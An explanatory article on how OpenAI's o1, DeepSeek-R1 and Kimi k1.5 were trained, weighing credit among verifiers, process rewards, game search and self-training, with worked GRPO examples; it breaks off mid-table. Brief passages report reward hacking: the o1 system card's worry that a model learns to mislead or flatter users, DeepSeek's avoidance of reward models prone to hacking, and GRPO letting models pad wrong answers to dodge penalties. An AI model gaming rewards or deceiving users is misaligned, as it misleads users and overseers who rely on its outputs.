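# What the Published Recipes for Reasoning Models Show About Which Earlier Research Mattered

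## What is a reasoning model, and which earlier research could claim credit for it?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length before answering, and that learned to do this through reinforcement learning, a training method that scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model accordingly. OpenAI released a preview of the first one, o1, on 12 September 2024. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, followed in January 2025 with R1 and Kimi k1.5. On a hard school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's older model GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

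OpenAI kept most of its method private, but DeepSeek and Moonshot published theirs in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, and *Kimi k1.5* (2025), by the Kimi Team. With these papers, we can ask which earlier research ended up in the recipe. Several groups of researchers could claim credit. Some had built programs that play Go and poker, some had fine-tuned models on correct answers the models had generated themselves, and some had trained models to judge the work of other models, often because they worried about how humans would supervise AI systems. The question also matters because work meant to keep AI under control may have made it more capable.

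### From text prediction to a chain of thought

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. The task is to find how many cookies each person eats, and the answer is 6. The problem is small enough to serve as the example for all the concepts that follow.

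Training starts with pretraining. A network with random starting values processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each adjustment makes the actual next token more probable given the tokens before it (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). The result is a base model, which continues text but hasn't yet been taught to follow instructions. Given the cookie problem, it may write a solution, because its training text contained many worked exercises, or it may write another exercise about Beth.

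A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. For the cookie problem, it could read "4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 16 = 6." The model predicts each new token from the text so far, so it can use the 96 it has already written when it divides by 16. Writing the steps made a big difference even for a small model with 6 billion parameters. Cobbe and colleagues found that it scored 20.6% on GSM8K when fine-tuned to write the steps first, but 5.2% when fine-tuned to give only the answer.

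### Four attempts at the cookie problem

In reinforcement learning, the model is called the *policy*. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Drawing tokens one at a time from these probabilities produces a *sample*, which here is one complete solution. Because the draws are random, the same problem can yield different samples. A *reward* is a number that scores a sample, and an *update* is a small change to the model's parameters that makes samples with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely.

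Take four invented samples:

| Working | Answer | Outcome reward | Verdict on each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 1 | right, right, right |
| 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | 1 | wrong |
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 8 | 8 | 0 | right, right, wrong |
| 4 × 12 = 48; 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | 0 | wrong, wrong |

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so both solutions that end in 6 get 1 and the others get 0. The average is 0.5. In the simplest update, each sample's weight is its reward minus that average, so the solutions that end in 6 get +0.5 and the rest get −0.5. The update then raises the probability of every token in the positively weighted samples and lowers it for every token in the others. R1 and k1.5 both learned through refinements of this rule.

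The rule is crude, since it strengthens the nonsensical sum 4 + 2 as much as the proper solution. It also weakens the correct line 8 × 12 = 96 in the sample that got the last division wrong, while strengthening the same line in the proper solution. The rule still works over thousands of problems, because adding the first two numbers in the question seldom gives the right answer, and correct steps appear more often in solutions that reach it.

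Wang and colleagues show that several kinds of training fit one formula and differ in the weight they give each token. In pretraining, every token has weight 1. In self-training, where a developer fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, tokens in correct solutions have weight 1 and tokens in wrong solutions have weight 0. Reinforcement learning of the kind just described adds negative weights, so the model also learns from its failures. These methods are mathematically similar, which will matter when several research traditions could be credited with the same result.

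### Who judges, and what gets judged

A step reward scores the lines of a solution one by one. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the first serious mistake in a solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and everything after it as incorrect. This is why the table marks 48 ÷ 16 = 3 as wrong although the division itself is fine. A model trained on such labels, so that it can score new solutions step by step, is a process reward model, or PRM. ("Reward model" on its own covers any trained model whose output serves as a reward, whether it judges correctness, safety or what users like.)

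Step labels are expensive because the people who supply them have to understand the task. Outcome labels cost almost nothing once somebody knows the answer, but they accept the 4 + 2 solution. Uesato and colleagues were especially interested in that kind of error for safety reasons, because bad reasoning is easy to filter out when it leads to a wrong answer but much harder to catch when it leads to a right one.

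The field's terms for two kinds of judge are easy to confuse. The Kimi Team writes its reward as r(x, y, y\*), where x is the problem, y is the model's answer and y\* is the known correct answer; r is either 1 or 0. Anything that works this way is an *answer checker*. For the cookie problem, it compares the model's answer with 6. For a programming task, it runs the code against tests. A *verifier* is a trained model that receives the problem and the proposed solution without y\*, and estimates how likely the solution is to be correct. Cobbe and colleagues built theirs by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem, labelling each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and training a second model to predict the label.

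Answer checkers and verifiers are useful at different times. During training the developer has the answer key, so a checker is enough. When a user asks a new question there is no key, and only a verifier can tell a promising solution from a poor one. The published recipes don't always use the terms this way. Guo and colleagues list "a reliable verifier" among the things that unlock reasoning in a pretrained model, but they mean rules, and models that compare an answer with a known one. The Kimi Team's "reward model" for mathematics also receives the reference answer. Both are answer checkers, so assigning credit by counting the word "verifier" will give some of it to the wrong people.

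Another kind of judge, the *value function*, comes from the theory of reinforcement learning. It estimates the expected final reward from a partly finished solution. After "4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96" the value should be close to 1, since only an easy division remains. After "4 × 12 = 48" it should be low, though above zero, because the model might still go back and account for each batch holding two dozen. A process reward model would mark the 48 as a mistake. These categories are not always so distinct. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues made a prediction after every token, and they noted that it can be viewed as a value function.

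### More computation, and how to score it

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. One way to use more of it is to write a longer chain of thought. Guo and colleagues report that on 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024, R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, while GPT-4o produced an average of 711 output tokens. The other way is to draw several samples and choose among them. Majority voting takes the most common final answer. For the cookies, the four samples gave 6, 6, 8 and 3, so the vote returns 6. Re-ranking, or best-of-N, uses a verifier to score the N samples and keeps the highest-scoring one. Voting needs no extra model, but it fails whenever the most common answer is wrong. If a model usually misses the "two" in "two dozen", the vote will return 3.

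The choice of method changes the score, so published results are labeled with the method used. The most common label is pass@1, the chance that a single sample is right. Guo and colleagues estimate it by drawing k samples per question and averaging, pass@1 = (1/k) Σ pᵢ, where pᵢ is 1 if sample i is correct and 0 otherwise. On the cookie problem, the four samples give a pass@1 of 50%, while majority voting on the same samples gives 100%. A label such as pass@64 usually means that at least one of 64 samples was right, which is an even more lenient standard.

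Most of the numbers in this debate come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) invites students based on their scores in its two first-round contests, taking at least the top 2.5% from the AMC 10 and at least the top 5% from the AMC 12. The AIME has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it is easy for a program to check, and a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries. One question is worth nearly seven percentage points on a single exam, so a score from one attempt would be noisy, and DeepSeek averaged over 64 samples per question. Only the final answer is graded, so a model that reasoned like the 4 + 2 solution and got lucky would receive full credit.

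### Four lines of research with a claim

Oversight research studies how to supervise AI systems with human feedback, verifiers and critics. It is usually traced to Christiano and colleagues, who trained a reward model on human preferences in 2017. Cobbe and colleagues followed with verifiers in 2021, Uesato and colleagues with step-level feedback in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues with further work on process reward models in 2023. Cobbe and colleagues presented verifiers as a way to get more problems right, while Uesato and colleagues also hoped that reasoning humans can follow would help people detect deceptive behaviour.

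Research on game-playing programs contributed the idea that a system can improve by searching ahead and then learning from what the search found. The landmark works, all from 2017, are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero by Silver and colleagues and expert iteration by Anthony and colleagues. The Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible sequences of moves and concentrates on those with the best estimated results. Lecture slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026) begin their account of the research that led to o1 with search in poker and Go.

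Training on checked answers appears to have the most direct claim to credit. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, in which a model writes solutions, the developer keeps those with the right final answer, and the model trains on them before the next round. Wang and colleagues call the later version, which uses full reinforcement learning, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

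The last candidate is better base models, together with the engineering that makes large training runs possible. The scientific work includes the Transformer network of Vaswani and colleagues (2017), the scaling studies of Kaplan and colleagues (2020), and the chain-of-thought prompting of Wei and colleagues (2022), who got existing models to reason step by step by changing only the prompt. The engineering work includes Megatron (2020), software for training a model across many processors, and vLLM (2023), software for generating text from a model quickly.

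These lines of research overlap more than their names suggest. Uesato and colleagues, whose work belongs to oversight research, classify STaR as a form of expert iteration, which came from research on games. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers on checked answers. Giving one line all the credit would require explaining away many connections between them.

### What "mattered" can mean

Much of the disagreement about credit comes from using the word for three different claims. The weakest, *descent*, is that the recipe uses or adapts an earlier idea. A stronger claim, *contribution*, is that removing the idea would lower performance. The strongest, *counterfactual credit*, is that without the earlier research the result would have come later, in a worse form, or never.

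The learning algorithm in R1 shows how much these can differ. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had derived from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), published by Schulman and colleagues in 2017. PPO normally trains a value function alongside the policy. GRPO drops the value function and compares each sample with the others for the same question, much as in the cookie table. R1's algorithm therefore clearly descends from PPO.

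How much GRPO contributed is less clear. Guo and colleagues compared it with PPO on a set of mathematics problems, using a fairly small model (16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active at a time). PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the default value of λ, a setting that controls how much PPO relies on its value function, but nearly caught up when λ was set to 1.0. GRPO's measured contribution therefore looks large when the comparison is with carelessly tuned PPO, but its advantage over well-tuned PPO is mostly that it needs less memory and less tuning, at least at that scale.

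The counterfactual credit looks smaller still. If nobody had invented GRPO, DeepSeek could have used PPO at greater expense. Moonshot trained k1.5 with a different algorithm, published in the same month, and reached a similar score on the AIME (77.5%, compared with 79.8% for R1). An idea can therefore be central to a famous recipe and still have been replaceable. A failed project can also deserve counterfactual credit without leaving any trace in the final recipe, if it saves other researchers a year.

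A recipe is good evidence of descent, because the developer lists the parts. It is evidence of contribution only where the developer removed a part and reported the result. Counterfactual credit requires other evidence, especially about what competing groups were doing at the time and which substitutes they had.

### What the three companies disclosed

The companies disclosed very different amounts about their models. OpenAI published two texts about o1. The September 2024 post is a product announcement with benchmark results. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), issued on 5 December, is a safety document covering tests for forbidden content, attempts to trick the model out of its rules, false statements and bias. Its section on data and training is about a page long. It mentions reinforcement learning and broad categories of pretraining data, but names neither the algorithm nor the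 source of the reward. In the September post, OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's raw chains of thought from users, and this probably also explains why it disclosed so little about training. The absence of tree search or process reward models from these texts is no evidence that OpenAI didn't use them.

*DeepSeek-R1* is a traditional research report, and an unusually detailed one. DeepSeek gives the reward rules, equations, settings, number of training questions by subject and computing cost, and it released the trained models publicly. The company has expanded the report since January 2025, and the current version includes measurements from April 2025. DeepSeek is also the only one of the three to describe failed attempts to use process reward models and tree search, though it cautions that these failures do not prove the methods cannot work.

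*Kimi k1.5* is also a technical report, and it describes the training objective, the selection of problems and the computing system in detail. Moonshot stresses that it reached its results without tree search, value functions or process reward models, but describes no experiments with them. The report is therefore good evidence that a developer could match o1 on these benchmarks without those techniques, but little evidence about whether they would have helped.

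## What has OpenAI disclosed about how o1 was trained?

OpenAI has disclosed that it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and that the model improved with more of this training. It has not disclosed the algorithm, the source of the reward, or whether training involved step rewards or tree search. It has published results in which a trained scorer chose among o1's answers, which are the clearest link to earlier research on verifiers. Several members of the team have also said that a simple method overtook more elaborate ones during the project.

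### The training account, sentence by sentence

OpenAI wrote in its September 2024 launch post that it had used reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach the model to reason well before answering, and it called this training "highly data-efficient". This description doesn't specify whether the rewards came from an answer checker, a verifier or a process reward model, or whether "data-efficient" means that o1 needed few problems, few human labels or little text.

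OpenAI then reports that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose smoothly with the amount of reinforcement learning and also rose with the time the model spent thinking. OpenAI plots both trends with a logarithmic scale for computation, so each further gain of the same size takes a multiple of the computation the last one took. The first trend is good evidence that reinforcement learning contributed to the result. The second is harder to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it varied the thinking time.

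In a third passage, OpenAI says o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one fails. OpenAI doesn't explain there what in the training produced this behaviour. A developer might get it by rewarding correct final answers and waiting for it to appear, or by writing training examples in which a correction follows a mistake.

The training section of the system card adds little about reinforcement learning. OpenAI repeats that the models learn to refine their thinking, and says that reasoning helps them follow its safety policies. Most of the section describes the pretraining data. OpenAI used public web data and open-source datasets, paywalled and specialised material from commercial partners, and datasets it built itself. It filtered out personal information and harmful content. The public data included "reasoning data and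 scientific literature", but OpenAI doesn't say whether people or models wrote the reasoning data.

Later in the card, in a passage on deception, OpenAI considers whether o1 might learn to mislead users through reward hacking during "the RLHF alignment step". Training therefore seems to have included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences supplies the score. But OpenAI's example is a model that becomes too agreeable because it is trying to satisfy users, which has no obvious connection with solving mathematics problems.

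The benchmark results give a hint about which subjects o1's training problems covered, but less about how its answers were graded. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, o1 scored 92.8% on the physics questions, compared with 59.5% for GPT-4o, and it improved even more on competition mathematics. When human raters compared anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o, they strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. We would expect this pattern if most of the training problems had answers that a program could check, but also if a process reward model had scored the steps of mathematical solutions.

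### A trained scorer at answer time

OpenAI has said more about what it did with o1's answers after training. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a "learned scoring function" re-ranked 1,000 samples. The scoring function was a verifier, since it had to judge solutions without an answer key. Cobbe and colleagues had applied the same method to grade-school math problems in 2021.

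o1 solved 1.4 more problems per 15-question exam with re-ranking than with voting. Some of that gain may come from re-ranking 1,000 samples but voting among only 64, and OpenAI gives no score for voting among 1,000 or re-ranking 64 that would let us check. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it trained the scorer on final answers, individual steps or something else, or whether the same scorer supplied rewards during o1's training. About three quarters of the improvement over GPT-4o's 12% came with a single sample, without voting or re-ranking.

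The second use of a scorer was at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and entered the resulting system, o1-ioi, under the contestants' rules, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Choosing the submissions at random instead would have scored 156 points on average.

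*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the selection method. The contest divides each problem into subtasks, and the system sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask. The model also wrote code to generate 256 random test inputs and validators to check that they were legitimate. The system ran the sampled programs on these inputs and grouped programs with identical outputs into clusters. It then scored each program using the learned scoring function, its errors on the model's own tests and its results on the public tests. A cluster's score was the average score of its programs, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it. OpenAI tuned the weights by simulating earlier olympiads. The system cycled through the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and each time submitted the best program from the best cluster.

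The scorer was thus one of three signals, and the 57-point gain came from the whole method. Results from simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, partly show how much each part contributed. Without any selection, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2092, and the complete method raised it to 2214. Running the code against known tests, a form of answer checking, therefore accounts for 285 of the 407 rating points gained. The remaining 122 came from the learned scorer, the clustering and the model's own tests combined.

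### o3 and the end of hand-built selection

The same paper covers early versions of o3, o1's successor. OpenAI evaluated them on the 2024 olympiad problems after the event. A gold medal required about 360 points out of 600.

| System | How OpenAI chose the submissions for each problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 at random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 by clustering, tests and a learned scorer | 213 |
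| o1-ioi | 10,000, with no selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | the 50 that used the most computation, out of 1,024 | 395.64 |

o3 still needed a rule for choosing 50 programs out of 1,024, but the rule involved no trained scorer, no clustering and no division into subtasks. The model had taken over some of the checking. On problems where a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared its output with that of the fast program. According to OpenAI, nobody designed this strategy for o3, and it emerged from reinforcement learning.

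The result shows that a model can reach gold-medal level without the elaborate selection method. The method may still be useful, because o3 also had far more training computation and fresher data than o1-ioi, and OpenAI reports no run that combines o3 with the old method. Other developers went on using selection. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports gold-medal performance on the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, by generating many programs, then clustering and ranking them. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines reinforcement learning on the results of running code with repeated refinement at answer time. Selection and further training look like partial substitutes, and which is the better choice depends on the starting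 model.

The 2025 paper also reports that OpenAI trained o1, but not o1-preview, to write and run code while reasoning, so the model could test a program and fix it within a single sample. OpenAI doesn't say how it rewarded the model, only that programming problems are "objectively gradable" and therefore suit the study of reasoning. Most readers will infer from this that the model was rewarded for passing tests.

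### What outside experts guessed

Before DeepSeek and Moonshot published their recipes, outside researchers had to reconstruct o1's training method from a few sentences by OpenAI. In their autumn 2024 lecture slides, *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, Rush and Ritter drew on conversations with experts, published papers and rumours on social media. They assumed that o1 was a single model writing one continuous chain of thought, and considered four possible training methods, which they called "suspects". The cookie problem, whose answer is 6, can illustrate each one.

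*Guess and check* trains the model on its own solutions that end in the correct answer, 6. Rush and Ritter liked that the method was simple and had worked well in earlier research, but they saw no evidence that it would teach a model to plan or correct itself, and they considered it an inefficient way to search.

With *process rewards*, a trained guide scores the solution as the model writes it, and might steer the model away from "4 × 12 = 48" before it builds on the mistake. The model then trains on the solutions that end correctly. Published results showed that such guides help, but Rush and Ritter doubted whether they were enough for planning and noted that the guide would somehow have to merge with the model into one chain of thought.

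*Search in the style of AlphaZero* explores branching continuations, labels them by whether they end in 6, trains both the model and the guide on the results, and repeats. AlphaZero's success, the most famous in reinforcement learning, was a reason to think o1 was trained this way. But the algorithm is complex, keeping many partial solutions open takes a lot of computation, and comments and rumours from OpenAI suggested otherwise.

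In *learning to correct*, the developer starts with a failed solution, such as one that counts 48 cookies, and searches for a continuation that corrects the mistake and reaches 6. The developer then trains the model on the whole text, including the mistake. This would explain why o1 backtracks, but there was little evidence for it and the training was complicated. One risk was that the model would learn to ignore the faulty part.

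Rush and Ritter didn't rank the four in their slides. Rush reportedly leaned towards something involving process rewards, which had published evidence behind them and were simpler than a full tree search. The slides also describe OpenAI as mainly interested in learned verifiers, citing its 2021 and 2023 papers. The experts were therefore inferring the recipe partly from OpenAI's earlier publications. That was reasonable, but it means their belief is not independent evidence that those papers mattered.

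Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the non-profit institute AI2, first thought that o1 used process rewards in training and a step-by-step verifier when answering. In early December, before the recipes came out, he argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) that OpenAI had instead used large-scale reinforcement learning with outcome rewards on problems with checkable answers. He based this partly on his team's experience training a smaller model on outcome rewards, which began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" when they trained it for longer than was useful.

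Lambert also showed that OpenAI could have produced the plot of accuracy against thinking time without search, by sampling many answers, grouping them by length and plotting the accuracy of each group. His new account still allowed for some judging of the reasoning itself, because he suspected that OpenAI used language models to find where a failed chain of thought went wrong and to write a better next step. He called this close in spirit to process rewards.

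### Who built o1

OpenAI published a list of o1's contributors, which includes several people who worked on earlier papers. The 2021 verifier paper had twelve authors, and seven are on the list, including Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and Jerry Tworek, who led the reasoning research overall. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI's 2023 paper on process reward models, had ten authors, and five are on the list, including its first author, Hunter Lightman. Francis Song, who worked with Uesato on the 2022 study of step-level feedback, was one of o1's 21 "foundational contributors". Uesato is also listed, but under safety evaluations.

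Researchers from the other lines of research also worked on o1. Noam Brown, another foundational contributor, had built the poker program Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm. Jason Wei was the first author of the 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting. Lukasz Kaiser, one of o1's leaders, co-wrote both the 2017 Transformer paper and the verifier paper.

This overlap proves that the team knew the earlier methods first-hand, and makes it very likely that the "learned scoring function" derives from OpenAI's own work on verifiers. It can't show which methods OpenAI used in training, because researchers bring general skills, test problems and knowledge of what failed, as well as techniques. Brown's presence is equally consistent with a recipe that uses tree search and one written by people who had learned its limits.

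### What the team has said

Brown, Lightman and their colleague Ilge Akkaya discussed the project in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast interview from autumn 2024. Lightman had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to make its models better at mathematics, and his group had built "various different bespoke systems" to do it. Then a model trained with the new method, plus "a bunch of fixes and changes", scored higher than all of them. When he read its chains of thought, he saw it stop, write that a step was wrong and go back.

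Brown's account is similar. The team had long discussed how to make a model backtrack and had tried several ideas. Eventually they decided to let the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline", and backtracking and self-correction appeared almost by themselves. Brown learned from games that systems generally do better with more time to think. AlphaGo took about 30 seconds over a move, and was noticeably worse than top humans when it had to play instantly. But he said its tree search worked for Go and not for poker, while o1's way of thinking was general.

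These statements are evidence against the idea that o1's success depended on complicated methods, and they carry some weight because Lightman was in effect saying that his own earlier projects had lost out. But they don't show what the reward was, since OpenAI could have trained the model to think for longer with either outcome rewards or step rewards. All three speakers also worked for OpenAI, which was keeping the recipe secret, and the interviewer acknowledged that they could say only so much.

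TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* reports that Lightman joined a mathematics team, MathGen, in 2022, and that OpenAI's breakthrough came in 2023, when it combined language models, reinforcement learning and extra computation at answer time in a project first named Q\* and later Strawberry. A separate team under Daniel Selsam developed the idea further, and its work became part of o1. TechCrunch notes that none of the individual techniques was new. The article is less reliable on who deserves credit, because it says the breakthrough allowed OpenAI to introduce chain of thought, which Wei and colleagues had published in 2022.

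Two months before o1's launch, Reuters, in *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'*, described demonstrations of the system on hard science and mathematics questions. According to Digital Trends, Reuters also reported that the system resembled the self-training method STaR. The resemblance is plausible, but a report from before the release can't establish how much of STaR remained in the finished model.

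OpenAI has published no recipe for o1, but its staff said more about it in 2025 and 2026. The most senior was Tworek, who gave an interview to Core Memory, *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), days after leaving the company in January 2026. According to Stellar Moments' summary, *Jerry Tworek* (2026), he recalled a handful of "dreamers" who wanted to add reinforcement learning to language models while most people were betting on more pretraining. Tworek thought that earlier game-playing systems had fallen short because they started with no knowledge of the world. In his view, pretraining supplied that knowledge, and reinforcement learning could then teach skills.

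Josh McGrath, who works on post-training at OpenAI, said in Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* that learning from human preferences and learning from checkable answers use the same mathematics but different data, and that checkable answers give a more trustworthy reward signal. If he is right, oversight research and training on checked answers share an algorithm, and the dispute over credit is largely about who saw the value of checkable answers.

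Ashvin Nair, a core contributor to o1 who later moved to the coding company Cursor, criticized the academic research he had trained in. In Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), he said that the field had been excited about value functions and off-policy learning (learning from attempts that a different policy produced) from about 2015, but that this work "hasn't really panned out". He thought that researchers had used methods with too many settings and fitted them to the benchmarks, while simple ideas with few settings worked at scale. He was describing the field, not the methods used in o1. He also said that the major laboratories had converged on similar approaches to reinforcement learning, which makes the published recipes a reasonable but indirect guide to what OpenAI was doing by then.

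## How did DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 learn to reason?

DeepSeek and Moonshot used much the same method to train their models to reason. The model wrote several solutions to a question with a known answer, an answer checker marked each one right or wrong, and an update made the right ones more likely. DeepSeek first tried this on a base model without showing it any worked examples. The result, R1-Zero, came within two percentage points of the finished R1 on the AIME. Moonshot began by fine-tuning k1.5 on a small set of long solutions. The two companies derived their learning rules differently, but the rules weight right and wrong answers in almost the same way.

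### One training step of R1-Zero

Developers usually fine-tune a base model on examples of good answers before they apply reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero to see what reinforcement learning would produce by itself. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for its general-purpose model V3.

DeepSeek puts each question into a short template with instructions to write the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. The template has no instructions to check the work or try a second approach. DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* that it left these out to observe how the model developed without them.

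The model then writes 16 solutions to the question. Each training step covers 32 questions, or 512 solutions, which DeepSeek scored with two rules. The accuracy rule applies only to the final answer. In mathematics, the model has to put its answer in a box, and a program compares it with the answer key. In programming, the code has to pass a set of tests. The format rule rewards putting the reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek used no trained reward model at this point, partly because it had found such models prone to reward hacking.

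GRPO turns the 16 rewards into 16 weights, which researchers call *advantages*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of solution i, and the mean and standard deviation cover the 16 solutions to the same question. Suppose that 4 of the 16 are right, and leave the format reward aside. The mean is 4/16 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right solution gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The weights change with the number of right solutions:

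| Right solutions out of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Weight of a right solution | Weight of a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0 | no signal | no signal |

A rare success gets a large positive weight and a rare failure a large negative one. If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This is common for hard questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of solving the question and G is the number of solutions sampled. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, all the solutions get the same reward in 44% of cases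 with 16 solutions and in 66% with 8. The method therefore works only if the model can already solve some of the questions some of the time.

The last part of the step is the update. GRPO adjusts the model to raise the average, over all solutions, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·KL

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of solution i under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. It starts at 1 and changes as the model is updated, because DeepSeek generates 8,192 solutions at a time and updates the model on them in 16 portions. The clipping removes any incentive to make a right solution more than 1 + ε times as probable as it was, or a wrong one less than 1 − ε times as probable. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty. DeepSeek replaced the reference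 copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still end up far from where it began.

GRPO gives every token in a solution the same weight, so it still doesn't distinguish a sound solution from one that reaches the right answer by luck.

### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. The first version of DeepSeek's report, from January 2025, gave 71.0% for a single sample and the same 86.7% with voting. The revised single-sample score puts R1-Zero ahead of the 74.4% that OpenAI reported for o1 in September 2024, instead of a little behind it. It also reduces the gap between R1-Zero and the finished R1, which scored 79.8%, from 8.8 points to 1.9. On this exam, reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards was enough to nearly match R1, without human examples or a trained judge.

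Most of the improvement came on hard problems. DeepSeek tracked the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 soon reached 90–95% and stayed there. It rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4, and from about 55% to 90% on level 5.

The solutions also became much longer, growing from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek counted words that suggest the model is reconsidering, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared now and then between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. Partway through one algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait", described an "aha moment", and started again from the beginning. Length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek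 raised the limit on solution length, so the jump reflects that decision as well as what the model learned.

DeepSeek interprets the growth in response length as the model learning to improve its answers by reasoning for longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to be cautious about that interpretation. The paper tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions and found that its answers already included "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning, so training made an existing behavior more common. It also found that R1-Zero's solutions were not necessarily more accurate when the model went back over earlier steps.

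Their other reason is that the usual form of GRPO divides each solution's contribution by its length. A wrong solution of 1,000 tokens and a wrong one of 10,000 tokens may both have a weight of −0.58, but after the division each token of the longer one carries a tenth of the penalty. The model can thus reduce the penalty for being wrong by writing more. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It stopped wrong answers from growing ever longer without reducing accuracy. However, the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, so the division explains R1-Zero's long solutions only if DeepSeek's training software differed from the formula.

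Dividing by the standard deviation isn't clearly a mistake. Bay and Yearick proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of GRPO's update on a question is proportional to the standard deviation σ, while without the division it is proportional to σ². Under GRPO, a question with 1 right solution out of 16 therefore gets about half as strong an update as one with 8 right. Without the division, its update is about a quarter as strong. Liu and colleagues call this a bias towards very hard and very easy questions, but a developer may well want extra weight on the hard ones. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial questions, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

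### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but unpleasant to use. It mixed languages within a single chain of thought and often ignored users' instructions. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, compared with 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had built on the same base model without this kind of reasoning training. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages. The table shows how each stage changed the score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems.

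| Stage | What DeepSeek did | Hard LiveCodeBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
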